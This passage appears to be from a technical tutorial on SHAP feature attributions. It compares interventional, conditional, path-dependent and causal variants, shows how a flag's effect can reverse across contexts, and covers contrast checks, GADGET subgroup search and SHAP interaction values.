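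Rozenfeld also argues against conditional SHAP. With two variables, the conditional SHAP value is the average of the value if the first variable causes the second and the value if the second causes the first. In the original night-work example, the flag would get +3 for an agency worker if the contract determined the shift, and 0 if the shift determined the contract, so conditional SHAP gives +1.5. Rozenfeld concludes that the method treats correlation as causation and that analysts should avoid it. This objection is strong if SHAP values are meant to describe causes. It is weaker if they describe how much an observer learns about the prediction from each variable, which doesn't depend on the direction of cause.

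### The case for conditional SHAP

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, start from the idea that the value function should resemble the model's prediction when only some of the variables are known. The best guess, with the smallest expected squared error, is the conditional expectation. For example, an observer who knows that a worker comes from an agency would be wrong to assume a 50% chance of night work. Because variables in observational data are rarely independent, Aas and colleagues warn that assuming independence may give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They extended an existing SHAP algorithm to estimate the conditional distributions.

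Another objection to interventional SHAP is that it can run the model on cases that don't occur. Rozenfeld, who favours the method, gives the example of age and possession of a driving licence, where mixing values from different people produces ten-year-olds with licences. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a model in which one variable is the product of two others. After almost any substitution, that variable no longer equals their product. The training data contain no such cases, so the model's outputs for them are extrapolations, yet these outputs are used to calculate the SHAP values of real cases.

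When $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, interventional SHAP can give different values for two models that agree on every real case. The model $f' = x_1 + 4x_1(1 - x_2)$ matches the original model $f = x_1$ on all the data, because its extra term is zero whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal. Where both variables are 1, interventional SHAP gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ the values +0.5 and 0 for $f$, but +1.5 and −1 for $f'$. The difference comes entirely from the combination $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, which never occurs. Conditional SHAP gives both variables +0.25 in both models. Kumar and colleagues also cite work by Slack and others, who exploited this weakness to build models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on artificial ones, so that the explanations looked fair.

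The severity of the problem depends on the data, and correlation alone doesn't cause it. In the night-work example, agency staff on days and permanent staff on nights each make up 10% of the workforce, so every combination of contract and shift that interventional SHAP uses occurs among real workers. An analyst can check for rare or missing combinations by counting how often each combination of the flag and its strongest correlates occurs.

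Conditional SHAP has practical problems of its own. With $d$ variables, the analyst needs a conditional distribution for each of the $2^d$ sets of known variables. The analyst must estimate these directly from the data or use a second model, whose errors then affect the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi found that the results are highly sensitive to sparse data. Suppose the employer's dataset includes a payroll number, which the model ignores. Each number matches only one row, so knowing it reveals the prediction exactly, and conditional SHAP gives it credit as it would an exact copy of a variable the model uses.

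Kumar and colleagues also point out that adding a redundant column can change the credit given to every other variable. Suppose the sickness data contains a second, identical cough column. Under conditional SHAP, fever contributes +0.5 for the person with both symptoms if it comes before any cough column, and −1.5 otherwise. Fever comes first in half of the orders when there is one cough column, but in a third when there are two. Its SHAP value therefore falls from −0.5 to (0.5 − 2 × 1.5)/3 = −0.83, and each cough column gets −0.08, even though the model and the person are the same. If the copy were a harmless-looking stand-in for a sensitive variable, two auditors could get different figures for the same model because one counted the copy as a variable and the other didn't. Interventional SHAP would leave fever at −0.5 as long as the model ignored the copy. Kumar and colleagues regard the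 choice between the two methods as a catch-22 and doubt that Shapley values are a suitable general measure of importance.

### Explaining the model or the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP should depend on the purpose of the explanation. Interventional SHAP is "true to the model" because it credits only variables that the model uses, while conditional SHAP is "true to the data" because it spreads credit among correlated variables.

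Chen and colleagues first illustrated the difference between interventional and conditional SHAP with health survey data on 25,535 people. A linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some and reduced the shares of the other variables. Conditional SHAP can therefore help an auditor who suspects that a model has reconstructed a variable the developers left out, although Chen and colleagues note that a simple analysis of correlations can also help.

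To illustrate being true to the model, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the variables by SHAP value and changed as many as ten of them, in that order, to their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from interventional SHAP, so that ranking is more useful to an applicant who wants a different decision. This result was nearly inevitable, though. In a linear model, the interventional SHAP value is exactly how much the output changes when a variable moves to its average, while changing a variable that the model ignores has no effect.

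As an example of being true to the data, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise, so they knew which genes determined the response. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few variables from any correlated group. When they ranked genes by mean absolute SHAP, conditional SHAP found more of the 40 true genes than interventional SHAP, wherever the ranking was cut off. If the Lasso drops a true gene in favour of a correlated one, conditional SHAP can still credit the dropped gene.

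Interventional SHAP recovered about as many true genes as conditional SHAP had when it was applied to an Elastic Net, a related regression that shares coefficients among correlated variables. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values had taken six hours on a laptop. So even an analyst who cares about the data rather than the model may do better by changing the model than by changing the SHAP method.

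*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) makes the same distinction with a single model, $f = x_1$, in two settings. In a court, $x_1$ records whether a convict has offended before and $x_2$ records race. The convict is entitled to know that the model doesn't use race, so $x_2$ should get no credit. In a hospital, $x_1$ is a high heart rate and $x_2$ is obesity. A patient may want to know that losing weight could lower their heart rate and therefore their predicted risk, so $x_2$ should get some credit. That advice is sound only if obesity raises the heart rate, not merely if the two are correlated.

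Their remedy is to split each conditional SHAP value into two parts. The direct part is the variable's contribution through the model, given what is already known. The dependence part is its contribution through changed expectations about the unknown variables. The split is useful where conditional SHAP hides the sign of an effect. When agency status lowers absence by 3 days, the agency flag's value is −0.45 for an agency worker on day shifts (−1.95 direct, +1.5 dependence) and +0.45 for one on night shifts (−1.05 direct, +1.5 dependence). The direct part is negative for both workers, consistent with the 3-day reduction. Michiels and colleagues point out that the direct parts are not themselves SHAP values, because they don't add up to the prediction.

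A SHAP value can be true to the data without describing a cause. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Measured blood glucose rises by 40 units if the patient has diabetes and by 0.4 units for each gram of carbohydrate eaten. Breakfast has no connection with diabetes, yet conditional SHAP gives a large breakfast a negative value, as if it protected against the disease, because a high glucose reading is weaker evidence of diabetes in someone who has just eaten.

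Interventional SHAP doesn't solve this problem. A linear model fitted to such data would subtract about 0.007 from the predicted probability of diabetes for each gram of carbohydrate, to correct the glucose reading. A large breakfast would then get a negative interventional value too. This value describes the model accurately but doesn't measure the effect of breakfast. Martin and Haufe propose a new value function that treats the other variables as set by intervention instead of observed. This function assigns breakfast a value of zero, but the analyst must know the causal structure and assume there are no hidden common causes.

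### TreeSHAP without background data

TreeSHAP's original, path-dependent mode uses a third value function. The algorithm moves down each tree from the top, following the case's branch at splits on known variables. At splits on unknown variables, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went down it. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, show that the result matches interventional SHAP when the variables are independent, but generally matches neither of the other two methods when they are correlated, however large the dataset.

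A known variable affects only the weights of splits below it in the tree. Suppose absence rises by 10 days for agency staff on nights and for nobody else, with the workforce as before. The average prediction is now 4. Two trees can represent this rule, one splitting first on contract and the other first on shift. They make identical predictions, and because the example is symmetrical, training could produce either one.

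For an agency worker on nights, consider the tree that splits on contract first. If only the contract is known, the algorithm follows the agency branch, where 80% work nights, and calculates an average of 8 days. If only the shift is known, the algorithm ignores it at the contract split and weights the two branches equally, which gives 5 days, although 80% of night workers come from an agency. The agency flag therefore gets (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5 and night work gets (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The other tree swaps these values. Both interventional and conditional SHAP give each variable 3. The rankings over the whole workforce follow the same pattern.

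| Method | Mean absolute SHAP, agency flag | Mean absolute SHAP, night work |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Conditional | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Path-dependent, contract split first | 3.25 | 2.05 |
| Path-dependent, shift split first | 2.05 | 3.25 |

Filom and colleagues constructed a similar pair of trees that compute the same function and score almost equally on the criteria that training algorithms use to choose splits. Path-dependent SHAP ranks different variables first for the two trees on at least 27% of the data. In a model with hundreds of trees, the effects of different split orders may partly cancel out, but this isn't guaranteed. The path-dependent mode also gives no credit to a variable that appears in no tree, so it can't serve the main purpose of conditional SHAP.

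The documentation that Filom and colleagues consulted listed the interventional mode as TreeExplainer's default. Current releases switch to the path-dependent mode when given no background data, so an analyst who wants interventional values should always pass background data and record that they did.

### Using a known causal order

Sometimes the analyst knows which of two correlated variables comes first. Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, proposed using this knowledge by dropping the symmetry condition, which gives equal credit to equally informative variables. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes precede their effects, usually with the conditional value function. Partial knowledge is enough, because pairs of variables with no known order can appear in either order.

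In the original night-work example, suppose the employer assigns shifts according to contract, so the only permitted order is contract, then shift. For an agency worker on nights, the agency flag moves the expected prediction from 5 to 8 and gets +3. Night work then moves it from 8 to 10 and gets +2. The flag's +3 equals its SHAP value in the earlier model that had no night-work variable. The flag's credit now includes the whole difference between agency and permanent staff, even though the model uses only the shift.

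van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, apply the idea to 845 patients with colorectal cancer. They predict survival without relapse from gene activity, tumour stage, age, sex and the tumour's location. Since genes can influence the outcome by advancing the disease, they require genes to come before tumour stage. For a linear model $f = \beta_1 G + \beta_2 D$, in which stage $D$ rises on average by $\gamma$ for each unit of the gene variable $G$, the gene variable's asymmetric value is $(\beta_1 + \beta_2\gamma)G$. This is its direct effect plus its effect through stage. Interventional SHAP gives it only $\beta_1 G$.

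They measured performance with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. Guessing gives a C-index of 0.5. Their best model, a random forest, scored 0.754, and a version trained without the genetic variables scored 0.731. That small drop suggests genes hardly matter. They used SAGE, the measure of predictive performance introduced earlier, to divide the full model's performance among its variables.

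| Variables | Share of C-index, all orders | Share of C-index, genes before stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age, sex and tumour location | 0.033 | 0.019 |

Genes ranked first even without the causal order, so it was mainly dividing shared information between genes and stage that corrected the impression left by the small drop. Adding the causal order almost inevitably widened the gap, because it credits genes with the information they share with stage. The result is only as reliable as the assumption that genes come before stage, and van de Wiel and colleagues warn against reading even asymmetric values as causal without further assumptions.

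Heskes and colleagues introduced causal Shapley values in 2020. Michiels and colleagues explain that these values are also based on setting the known variables, but in the world instead of in the model's inputs. If contract determines shift, setting a worker's contract to agency changes the chance of night work to 80%, and the flag gets credit. If the plant determines both, setting the contract doesn't change the shift, and the flag gets no credit. Conditional SHAP can't distinguish these cases, and asymmetric values distinguish them only as far as the chosen order reflects the difference. Causal values require more knowledge, because the analyst has to know whether each correlation comes from one variable acting on another or from a common cause. Van de Wiel and colleagues note that this knowledge is often missing in clinical work.

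### Choosing by the question

The table gives the agency flag's SHAP value for an agency worker in the original night-work example, where the model uses only the shift.

| Question | Method | Flag's SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use the flag, and how strongly? | Interventional | 0 |
| How much does the flag reveal about the prediction, whether or not the model uses it? | Conditional | +1.5 |
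| How much of the prediction traces back to the flag, if contract determines shift? | Asymmetric, flag first | +3 |

When a flag ranks near the top, an analyst usually wants to know first how the model uses it, and should start with interventional SHAP. If other variables almost determine the flag, so that some combinations are rare or absent in the data, its SHAP value may depend on extrapolation. The analyst should then either compute conditional SHAP values as well or treat the correlated variables as one group.

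If the flag ranks high under conditional SHAP but close to zero under interventional SHAP, the model is getting the flag's information from correlated variables, and changing the flag alone would hardly alter its predictions. Asymmetric and causal values are worth computing only if the analyst can justify the causal order with evidence other than the correlation, such as a written rule that assigns shifts by contract.

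## Checking whether the effect changes direction

Interventional SHAP can show that a model uses a flag, but the analyst still needs to know whether the flag moves predictions the same way in every context. A small model shows how a flag can rank high without doing so:

$$f = 3st + u.$$

The flag $s$ is +1 for members of the group and −1 for everyone else. The variable $t$ is a context, such as which of two plants a worker belongs to, and $u$ is unrelated to both. All three are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1.

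### A high rank with no average effect

The average output is 0. If only the flag $s$ is known, the expected output is still 0, because $t$ is as likely to be −1 as +1. If both $s$ and $t$ are known, the expected output is $3st$. The flag adds 0 if it comes before $t$ and $3st$ if it comes after, so its SHAP value is the average of the two, $1.5st$. By the same reasoning, $t$ also has a SHAP value of $1.5st$. The SHAP value of $u$ is $u$ itself.

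| Flag $s$ | Context $t$ | SHAP value of $s$ | Contrast (change in output when $s$ goes from −1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1.5 | +6 |
| +1 | −1 | −1.5 | −6 |
| −1 | +1 | −1.5 | +6 |
| −1 | −1 | +1.5 | −6 |

Mean absolute SHAP is 1.5 for $s$, 1.5 for $t$ and 1 for $u$, so the flag ties for first. Yet members and non-members have the same average output, and the flag's average contrast is zero. $u$ ranks last but is the only variable with a consistent direction, because switching it from −1 to +1 always adds 2 to the output.

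The flag's bar also understates the size of its contrasts. In the model $3s + u$, switching the flag always adds 6, and the flag's mean absolute SHAP is 3. In $3st + u$, switching the flag still changes the output by 6, but SHAP splits the interaction equally between the two variables, so the bar shrinks to 1.5. If the sign of the contrast depended on two context variables, as in $3stw + u$, the flag would get a third of the interaction and its bar would shrink to 1.

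### When one context is more common

If $t$ is now +1 in 70% of cases, with the same model, its average is 0.4. Learning that someone is a member then raises the expected output from 0 to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. A member's SHAP value is (1.2 + 3)/2 = +2.1 where $t$ is +1, and (1.2 − 3)/2 = −0.9 where $t$ is −1. Non-members get −2.1 and +0.9, respectively.

The flag's mean absolute SHAP rises to 0.7 × 2.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.74, while that of $t$ falls to 1.26, so the flag now ranks first on its own. The flag's SHAP values average +1.2 for members and −1.2 for non-members, and the correlation between these values and the flag is about +0.66. These figures suggest that membership raises the output, but it lowers the output by 6 in 30% of cases.

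If $t$ were +1 in 30% of cases instead, members would average −1.2 and the same analyst would report the opposite direction, even though only the mix of cases had changed. The average direction therefore depends on both the model and the population, so it may be different at another site or in another year.

### What to report beside the ranking

The first step is to plot the flag's SHAP values separately for members and non-members. In $3st + u$, each group forms two clusters, one on each side of zero. An analyst who already suspected $t$ could colour the dots by $t$ to see which context goes with which cluster.

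For a report with many variables, the signed mean, the standard deviation, and the share of SHAP values above zero in each group are more practical than a plot. The signed mean must be calculated separately for each group because positive and negative values tend to cancel over the whole dataset, as fever's did. The table gives these figures for members in four models. The two contexts are equally common except in the second row.

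| Model | Mean absolute SHAP of flag | Members' mean | Standard deviation | Share above zero | Contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3st + u$ | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 50% | +6 or −6, equally often |
| $3st + u$, $t = +1$ in 70% | 1.74 | +1.2 | 1.37 | 70% | +6 in 70%, −6 in 30% |
| $2s + 3st + u$ | 2 | +2 | 1.5 | 100% | +10 or −2, equally often |
| $2s + u$ | 2 | +2 | 0 | 100% | always +4 |

In the third row, membership lowers the output by 2 in half the cases, but the beeswarm plot doesn't reveal this. Every member has a positive SHAP value (+3.5 or +0.5) and every non-member a negative one, so the two colours fall on opposite sides of zero, as they would for a flag with a consistent effect. Separated colours therefore don't rule out a reversal, although under interventional SHAP, finding the same colour on both sides of zero is good evidence of one.

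Only the standard deviation differs between the third and fourth rows, and it can't show whether the effect changes direction either. The model $4s + 3st + u$ has the same standard deviation of 1.5, but its contrasts are +14 and +2, so its flag always raises the output, though by very different amounts.

Okeson and colleagues tried different supplementary measures. They trained one model on the Adult census data described earlier and another on NHANES, a US health survey, to predict the risk of death. They ranked each model's variables by mean absolute SHAP, by the range of SHAP values, by a "typical range" from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and by how often a variable was among a person's top three. Age came first by mean absolute SHAP in both models. In the NHANES model, the SHAP values for red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only those for the white cell count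 had a large typical range. A few unusual people probably account for the red cell count's large range.

Seven developers saw the standard ranking first, then all four rankings. Five looked for variables on which the rankings disagreed and used the disagreement to decide what to investigate. One traced capital gain's high average to outliers. The top-three ranking led another to check blood pressure, and they found patients with a diastolic pressure below 20, which is implausibly low and suggests missing or mistyped values. Since everyone saw the rankings in the same order, some of the benefit may have come from looking at the model a second time. The developers also worried about how long the comparison would take.

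These rankings are useful for finding outliers and influential minorities, but none of the four statistics shows the direction of an effect. The flag has the same results in $3st + u$ and $1.5s + u$: a mean absolute SHAP of 1.5, a range and typical range of 3, and a place in everyone's top three. An analyst checking for a reversal should include the signed figures for each group, then calculate the contrasts.

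### Contrasts, case by case and by subgroup

Calculating contrasts takes no special software. For each case, member or non-member, the analyst runs the model once with the flag on and once with it off, then subtracts the second prediction from the first. A histogram of these contrasts shows more directly than any plot of SHAP values whether the effect changes direction.

Three summaries are worth keeping: the average contrast, the share of contrasts with the opposite sign to the average, and a range that covers most cases, such as the 5th to the 95th percentile. For the 70% example, the average is +2.4, 30% of contrasts are negative, and the range is −6 to +6. A fitted model usually produces some tiny contrasts of either sign, so the analyst should choose a minimum size that matters before counting signs. The employer might ignore contrasts smaller than half a day of absence in either direction.

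The analyst should also average the effect separately for members and non-members. If most agency staff work at one plant and most permanent staff at the other, the average effect of agency status can be positive in one group and negative in the other. Switching a worker's status may also create unrealistic combinations, which the analyst can check for using the counts described earlier.

The next step is to average the contrasts within subgroups. Grouping the 70% example by $t$ gives +6 in one group and −6 in the other. Grouping it by $u$ gives +2.4 in both, which makes the effect look stable. Subgroup averages can reveal a reversal only if the analyst groups by the right variable. The histogram of individual contrasts should come first because it shows a reversal even when the cause is still unknown.

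### How the standard effect plots treat a reversal

Many analysts will know contrasts by other names. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) compares the plots that people most often use to show how a variable affects a model's predictions.

A partial dependence plot sets the variable to each possible value for every case in the data and plots the average prediction. For a flag, the plot has only two points, and the difference between them is the average contrast. In $3st + u$ with equally common contexts, the plot is flat. In the 70% version, it rises from −1.2 to +1.2. Neither plot shows that the contrast is −6 in some contexts.

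An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot draws the same predictions without averaging them, so each case has its own line. For a flag, each line rises or falls by that case's contrast. In the 70% example, 70% of the lines rise by 6 and the rest fall by 6, so the crossing is easy to see. With thousands of cases, the lines cover one another, and a histogram of the contrasts is easier to read. ICE plots show that effects differ between cases but don't identify the variable responsible.

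Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots can handle correlated variables. The method cuts a variable's range into intervals, averages the change in prediction from the lower to the upper end of each interval for the cases within it, and adds up these averages along the range. The model therefore never has to predict for a 20-year-old's record with the age changed to 80. But opposite effects within an interval still cancel when averaged, as they do in partial dependence. A flag has only one interval, from off to on. If every case is assigned to it, the ALE plot shows the average contrast again and loses its advantage for correlated variables.

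SHAP dependence plots put the variable's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Like ICE plots, they show individual cases, but at a reduced scale. Herbinger and colleagues simulated an outcome in which $x_1$ has a slope of +3 when $x_3$ is above zero and −3 otherwise, and trained a neural network on 500 cases. The ICE lines had slopes of about ±3, and the partial dependence curve was nearly flat. The slopes in the SHAP plot were half as steep as those in the ICE plot, for the same reason that the flag in $3st + u$ gets 1.5 instead of 3.

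### Searching for subgroups with a stable effect

With two or three candidate variables, an analyst can find the source of a reversal by grouping the contrasts by hand. Herbinger and colleagues automated the search for larger models with a method called GADGET. It divides the data into regions where a variable's effect varies as little as possible between cases, then draws a separate effect plot for each region.

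GADGET works much like a decision tree, but it splits the data to explain differences in effects instead of outcomes. For each possible cut-off on every variable, it adds up the squared distances between the individual effect curves and the average curve of their region. It keeps the split with the smallest total and repeats the search within each region until further splits bring little improvement.

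For a flag, this amounts to minimising the variance of the contrasts within regions. In $3st + u$ with equally common contexts, the contrasts are +6 and −6, with a variance of 36. Splitting on $u$ leaves the variance at 36 in both halves, while splitting on $t$ reduces it to zero because the flag's effect is then constant within each half.

In the simulation with slopes of +3 and −3, GADGET split at $x_3 = -0.003$, almost exactly where the slope changes. This single split removed 98.6% of the variation in the effect of $x_1$. The researchers then strengthened the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_3$, repeating the experiment 30 times at each level. Versions of GADGET based on partial dependence, ALE and SHAP all chose the right variable up to a correlation of 0.7. At 0.9, with a neural network, the partial dependence version chose the wrong variable in 30% of runs and the SHAP version in one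 run. The ALE version always chose the right one, probably because it avoids evaluating the network on combinations of values absent from the training data.

The SHAP version can also miss splits when several variables jointly determine the slope. In a simulation of this case with a boosted-tree model, it found a second level of splits in only 10% of runs, compared with about 90% for the other versions. SHAP divides an interaction among all the variables involved, so complicated interactions produce little variation in any one variable's SHAP values. Recalculating the SHAP values within each region after every split largely solved the problem but required much more computing.

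GADGET chooses one split at a time, so it can also miss a reversal. Suppose the flag raises the output by 6 when two context variables agree and lowers it by 6 when they differ, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either context variable alone leaves equal numbers of +6 and −6 on both sides, so no first split helps, and a rule that stops when improvements are small would end the search immediately. The histogram of contrasts would still show the reversal.

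A search over many variables can also find regions that reflect only noise. To guard against this, Herbinger and colleagues shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model, and measure how much each variable's effect varies, repeating the process perhaps 100 or 200 times. They treat a variable as interacting only if its effect varies more in the real model than in 95% of the models trained on shuffled outcomes. In their simulated data with no effects, this procedure wrongly flagged each variable as interacting about 5% of the time, as intended.

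One of their applications is a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle hire. On working days, its predictions peak at rush hour and dip around midday, while on other days the pattern is roughly the opposite. One split on the working-day flag removed 88% of the variation in effects. A single average for the flag would combine rush hours with midday hours, when the flag's effect is quite different.

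The second application uses COMPAS data on the predicted reoffending of 3,373 defendants. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model to reproduce a high or low risk rating from age, number of prior crimes, severity of the charge, ethnicity and gender. On average, the model predicted slightly higher risks for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, and for women than for men. GADGET split the data at an age of about 32, then by number of prior crimes. The gaps by ethnicity and gender were small for older defendants with few prior crimes and for younger defendants with many. They were substantial for older defendants with many prior crimes and for younger defendants with few, which the averages didn't show. Because the model imitates the COMPAS ratings, its gaps can't be attributed to the commercial system that produced those ratings.

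### What the sign of one SHAP value implies

Published studies often treat the sign of a SHAP value as the sign of an effect. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, which uses interventional SHAP to explain predicted risks, interprets a positive value to mean that the variable "generally increases the output of the model". In $3st + u$, the flag has a positive SHAP value for half of all members, although it doesn't generally increase the output.

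A weaker reading is that a member's positive value at least means membership raises the output for that member. This is true in $3st + u$ but false in $2s + 3st + u$, where members with $t = -1$ have a SHAP value of +0.5 and a contrast of −2. When the flag interacts with one other variable and is independent of the rest, a member's interventional SHAP value is

$$\phi = (1-p)\,\frac{\Delta(x) + \bar\Delta}{2},$$

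where $p$ is the share of members in the background data, $\Delta(x)$ is the contrast in the member's own context and $\bar\Delta$ is the average contrast. For the member with $t = -1$, this gives 0.5 × (−2 + 4)/2 = +0.5. In the sickness example, fever's contrast is −3 for a person with a cough and +1 on average, so the value is 0.5 × (−3 + 1)/2 = −0.5, as before.

The SHAP value therefore has the wrong sign when a case's own contrast is opposite to the average and smaller in size. Analysts are most likely to overlook these cases because the flag has a clear overall direction and the exceptions are mild. The case's own contrast gets less weight when more variables interact. In a model with $M$ variables, the step at which all the others are already known has a weight of $1/M$, and the rest goes to averages over other people's circumstances.

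Numeric variables add another problem because they can change by different amounts and in either direction. In the earlier example of $f(x) = x^2$, the SHAP value is +1/3 at both $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, although a small increase in $x$ lowers the output at −1 and raises it at 1. Changing the model's outputs elsewhere could shift the average enough to make the SHAP value at −1 negative, without changing how the model behaves near −1.

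Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general form of this difficulty in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. Their result applies to every method that, like SHAP, is both additive and linear, where linear means that a feature's share for the sum of two models equals the sum of its shares for each model. For moderately rich classes of models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves around a case.

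A proof that a method can fail doesn't show how often it fails on models people train. But in most of the experiments Bilodeau and colleagues ran, SHAP was close to guessing, so the problem isn't confined to contrived models. Their theorems assume variables with many possible values and don't apply directly to a flag, whose only other value is normally in the background data. For flags, the formula above is a better guide to when the sign will mislead.

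Their recommendation does apply here. They advise analysts to define exactly what they want to know, then evaluate the model repeatedly to find out. For age, this could mean predictions at many nearby ages. For a flag, it means two predictions per case, one for each value of the flag, which give the contrast.

### Credit for variables that can't change the prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use formal logic to raise a more radical objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a variable relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of variables whose values guarantee that prediction. They argue that irrelevant variables should get a SHAP value of zero and relevant ones should not, but SHAP meets neither requirement.

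Their simplest counterexample has three yes-or-no variables, with every combination of values equally likely. The first variable is a switch. If it is 1, the output copies the second variable, and if it is 0, the output copies the third. For the case (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. The first two values guarantee this, so the third variable is irrelevant, but its SHAP value is 1/8. It gets credit because, when the switch is unknown, learning that the third variable is 1 raises the expected output, from 1/2 to 3/4 if the second variable is also unknown.

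For the case (1, 1, 1), the output is 1 and the switch has a SHAP value of zero. The switch is still relevant by their definition because the first two values together guarantee the output. But the last two values also guarantee it, so changing the switch alone would make no difference. The SHAP value is therefore consistent with the contrast but not with relevance, which shows that relevance and contrast are different standards.

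The switch is another flag whose effect changes direction. Its contrast is +1 when only the second variable is 1, −1 when only the third is 1, and 0 otherwise. Its mean absolute SHAP value over all eight cases is 1/8, compared with 1/4 for each of the other two variables. It ranks last even though it determines which of the other two matters, so checking only the top of a ranking can miss a reversal.

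*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example in which SHAP ranks an irrelevant variable first. A decision tree with four yes-or-no variables predicts 1 if the first variable is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and predicts 0 otherwise. When all four are 0, the prediction is 0. Changing any one of the last three variables would change the prediction to 1, but changing the first would have no effect. Yet the first variable has a SHAP value of 0.17, and the others have −0.12 each. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such examples exist for every number of variables from four up.

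To see how common these problems are, Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four variables. In 99.7% of the functions, an irrelevant variable received a nonzero value in at least one case. By the same count, an irrelevant variable outranked a relevant one in 62% of the functions and came first in 1.9%. Across the roughly one million individual cases, an irrelevant variable outranked a relevant one in about 10% and came first in 0.16%.

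*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the objection that these functions are only toy examples, and answers that the vast number of counterexamples already proves that SHAP will mislead people about arbitrarily many classifiers. This shows that the problem exists, but not how often it arises in practice. The count treats every possible function as equally likely, so it is weak evidence about trained models, most of which are far more regular. The calculations also assume that every combination of inputs is equally common.

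A stronger reply is that relevance and SHAP measure different things. Relevance concerns what guarantees this prediction once the other values are fixed, while SHAP explains why the prediction differs from the average. In the four-variable tree, learning that the first variable is 0 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. This reply defends SHAP as a way of dividing credit, but it doesn't support the common assumption that changing the top-ranked variable would change the prediction, to which the tree is a counterexample.

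In *The Explanation Game*, the critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) now argue that Shapley values need not be abandoned, and propose a new definition of SHAP scores that avoids the flaws, with a practical way to estimate them. But *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still treats the use of Shapley values as a prime example of a provable lack of rigour. An analyst can check whether a flag's effect reverses without resolving this dispute, because contrasts are computed directly from the model's predictions and don't depend on any definition of credit.

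## Finding which variables the flag interacts with

A histogram of contrasts can show that a flag's effect changes direction, but not what makes it change. In $3st + u$, an analyst could find $t$ by trying both candidates, but a real model may have hundreds. SHAP interaction values give every pair of variables a number for each case, so the analyst can rank the other variables by how strongly they interact with the flag, much as SHAP values are used to rank individual variables.

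### Separating the interaction from the main effect

Lundberg and colleagues introduced SHAP interaction values in 2018, alongside TreeSHAP, by adapting an index from game theory. Take two variables $i$ and $j$, and suppose the variables in $S$ are already known. The quantity

$$\nabla_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

is the change in the expected prediction when both become known, beyond the changes that each brings alone. The interaction value is a weighted sum of this quantity over every set that contains neither variable:

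$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{2(M-1)} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \binom{M-2}{|S|}^{-1} \nabla_{ij}(S).$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of such sets with the same size as $S$, so every size has the same total weight. The weights add up to one half, because $i$ and $j$ each get half of the interaction. The whole interaction is therefore $\Phi_{ij} + \Phi_{ji}$, or twice the interaction value. The main effect is whatever remains of the SHAP value:

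$$\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_{ij}.$$

In the sickness example, the person with both symptoms has a score of 2, the average score is 3, and either symptom alone gives an expected score of 3.5. The interaction value is (2 − 3.5 − 3.5 + 3)/2 = −1. Fever's SHAP value is −0.5, so its main effect is −0.5 − (−1) = +0.5.

These parts also give the contrast. If the variables are independent and interact only in pairs, a member's contrast is

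$$\Delta(x) = \frac{\Phi_{ii} + 2\sum_{j \neq i}\Phi_{ij}}{1-p},$$

where $i$ is the flag and $p$ is the share of members in the background data. For the person with both symptoms, this is (0.5 − 2)/0.5 = −3, as before. With a single partner, the effect therefore reverses where the interaction value has the opposite sign to the main effect and is more than half its size. A smaller interaction value only weakens the effect.

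### How TreeSHAP computes the values

An interaction value is half the difference between two SHAP values of $i$, one calculated with $j$ known from the start and the other with $j$ unknown throughout. For the person with both symptoms, fever contributes 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 if the cough is known and 3.5 − 3 = +0.5 if it isn't, so the interaction value is half of −2, or −1.

TreeSHAP therefore runs twice for each variable, so the time needed for all pairs grows in proportion to the number of variables. For a kidney disease model with 333 variables, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that methods that treat the model as a black box would need over three years of processor time to get precise interaction values. An analyst who cares only about the flag needs only one pair of runs, with the flag known and then unknown, to get its interaction with every other variable.

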